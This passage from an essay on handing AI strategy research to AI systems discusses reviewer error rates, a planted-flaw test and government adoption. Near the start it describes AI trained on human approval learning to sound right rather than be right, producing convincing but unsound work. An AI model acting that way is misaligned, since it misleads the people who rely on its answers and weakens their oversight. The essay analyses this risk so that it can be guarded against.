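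The objection to delegation applies even to very capable systems. When people can't check an answer, training AI on their approval may reward it for sounding right rather than being right. Answers to broad questions about the future are the hardest to check, so these questions are the most dangerous to delegate, although they are also the ones people most want help with. *Which questions can't we punt?* recognises the danger that early systems will bury researchers in "convincing-seeming slop".

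Producing more papers doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI system writes 100 strategy papers, of which 10 are sound. If reviewers accept 90% of the sound papers and 40% of the unsound ones, they accept 9 sound papers and 36 unsound ones, so only a fifth of the accepted papers are sound. In a subject where reviewers could catch 99% of the unsound papers, about nine-tenths of the accepted papers would be sound. If the system wrote 10,000 papers, both shares would stay the same, but reviewers of the strategy papers would accept 3,600 unsound ones instead of 36.

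A funder could measure the 40% directly by having an AI system write strategy papers, half of them with a serious flaw planted, and counting how many of the flaws the reviewers find. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than honest mistakes, so the test would probably overstate how many honest mistakes reviewers catch, but a bad score would still be a clear warning.

People may also need to keep doing some of this research so that they can supervise AI doing it. One commenter on the post observed that it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do well. A strategist who has worked through a question herself has a better idea of where a false argument about it would go wrong, so early work can be worth doing even if AI later produces a better answer. The same commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research for its own sake, or only to make the eventual handover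 to AI go well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building tools for that handover now, including AI forecasters and assistants that check claims during a discussion. Forethought's *Design sketches* adds that if many people had access to similar analyses, they would be harder to manipulate. Forecasting tools have the advantage that people can score them on events that resolve within months, though a good record on next year's elections is only limited evidence that they can forecast the next century.

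Someone would still have to act on better answers. Forethought notes that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. They might likewise follow a superintelligent adviser only when they liked its advice. In early 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Changing procurement rules and training staff takes years, so governments that hope to rely on AI for strategic advice would have to start before the advice is good enough to follow.
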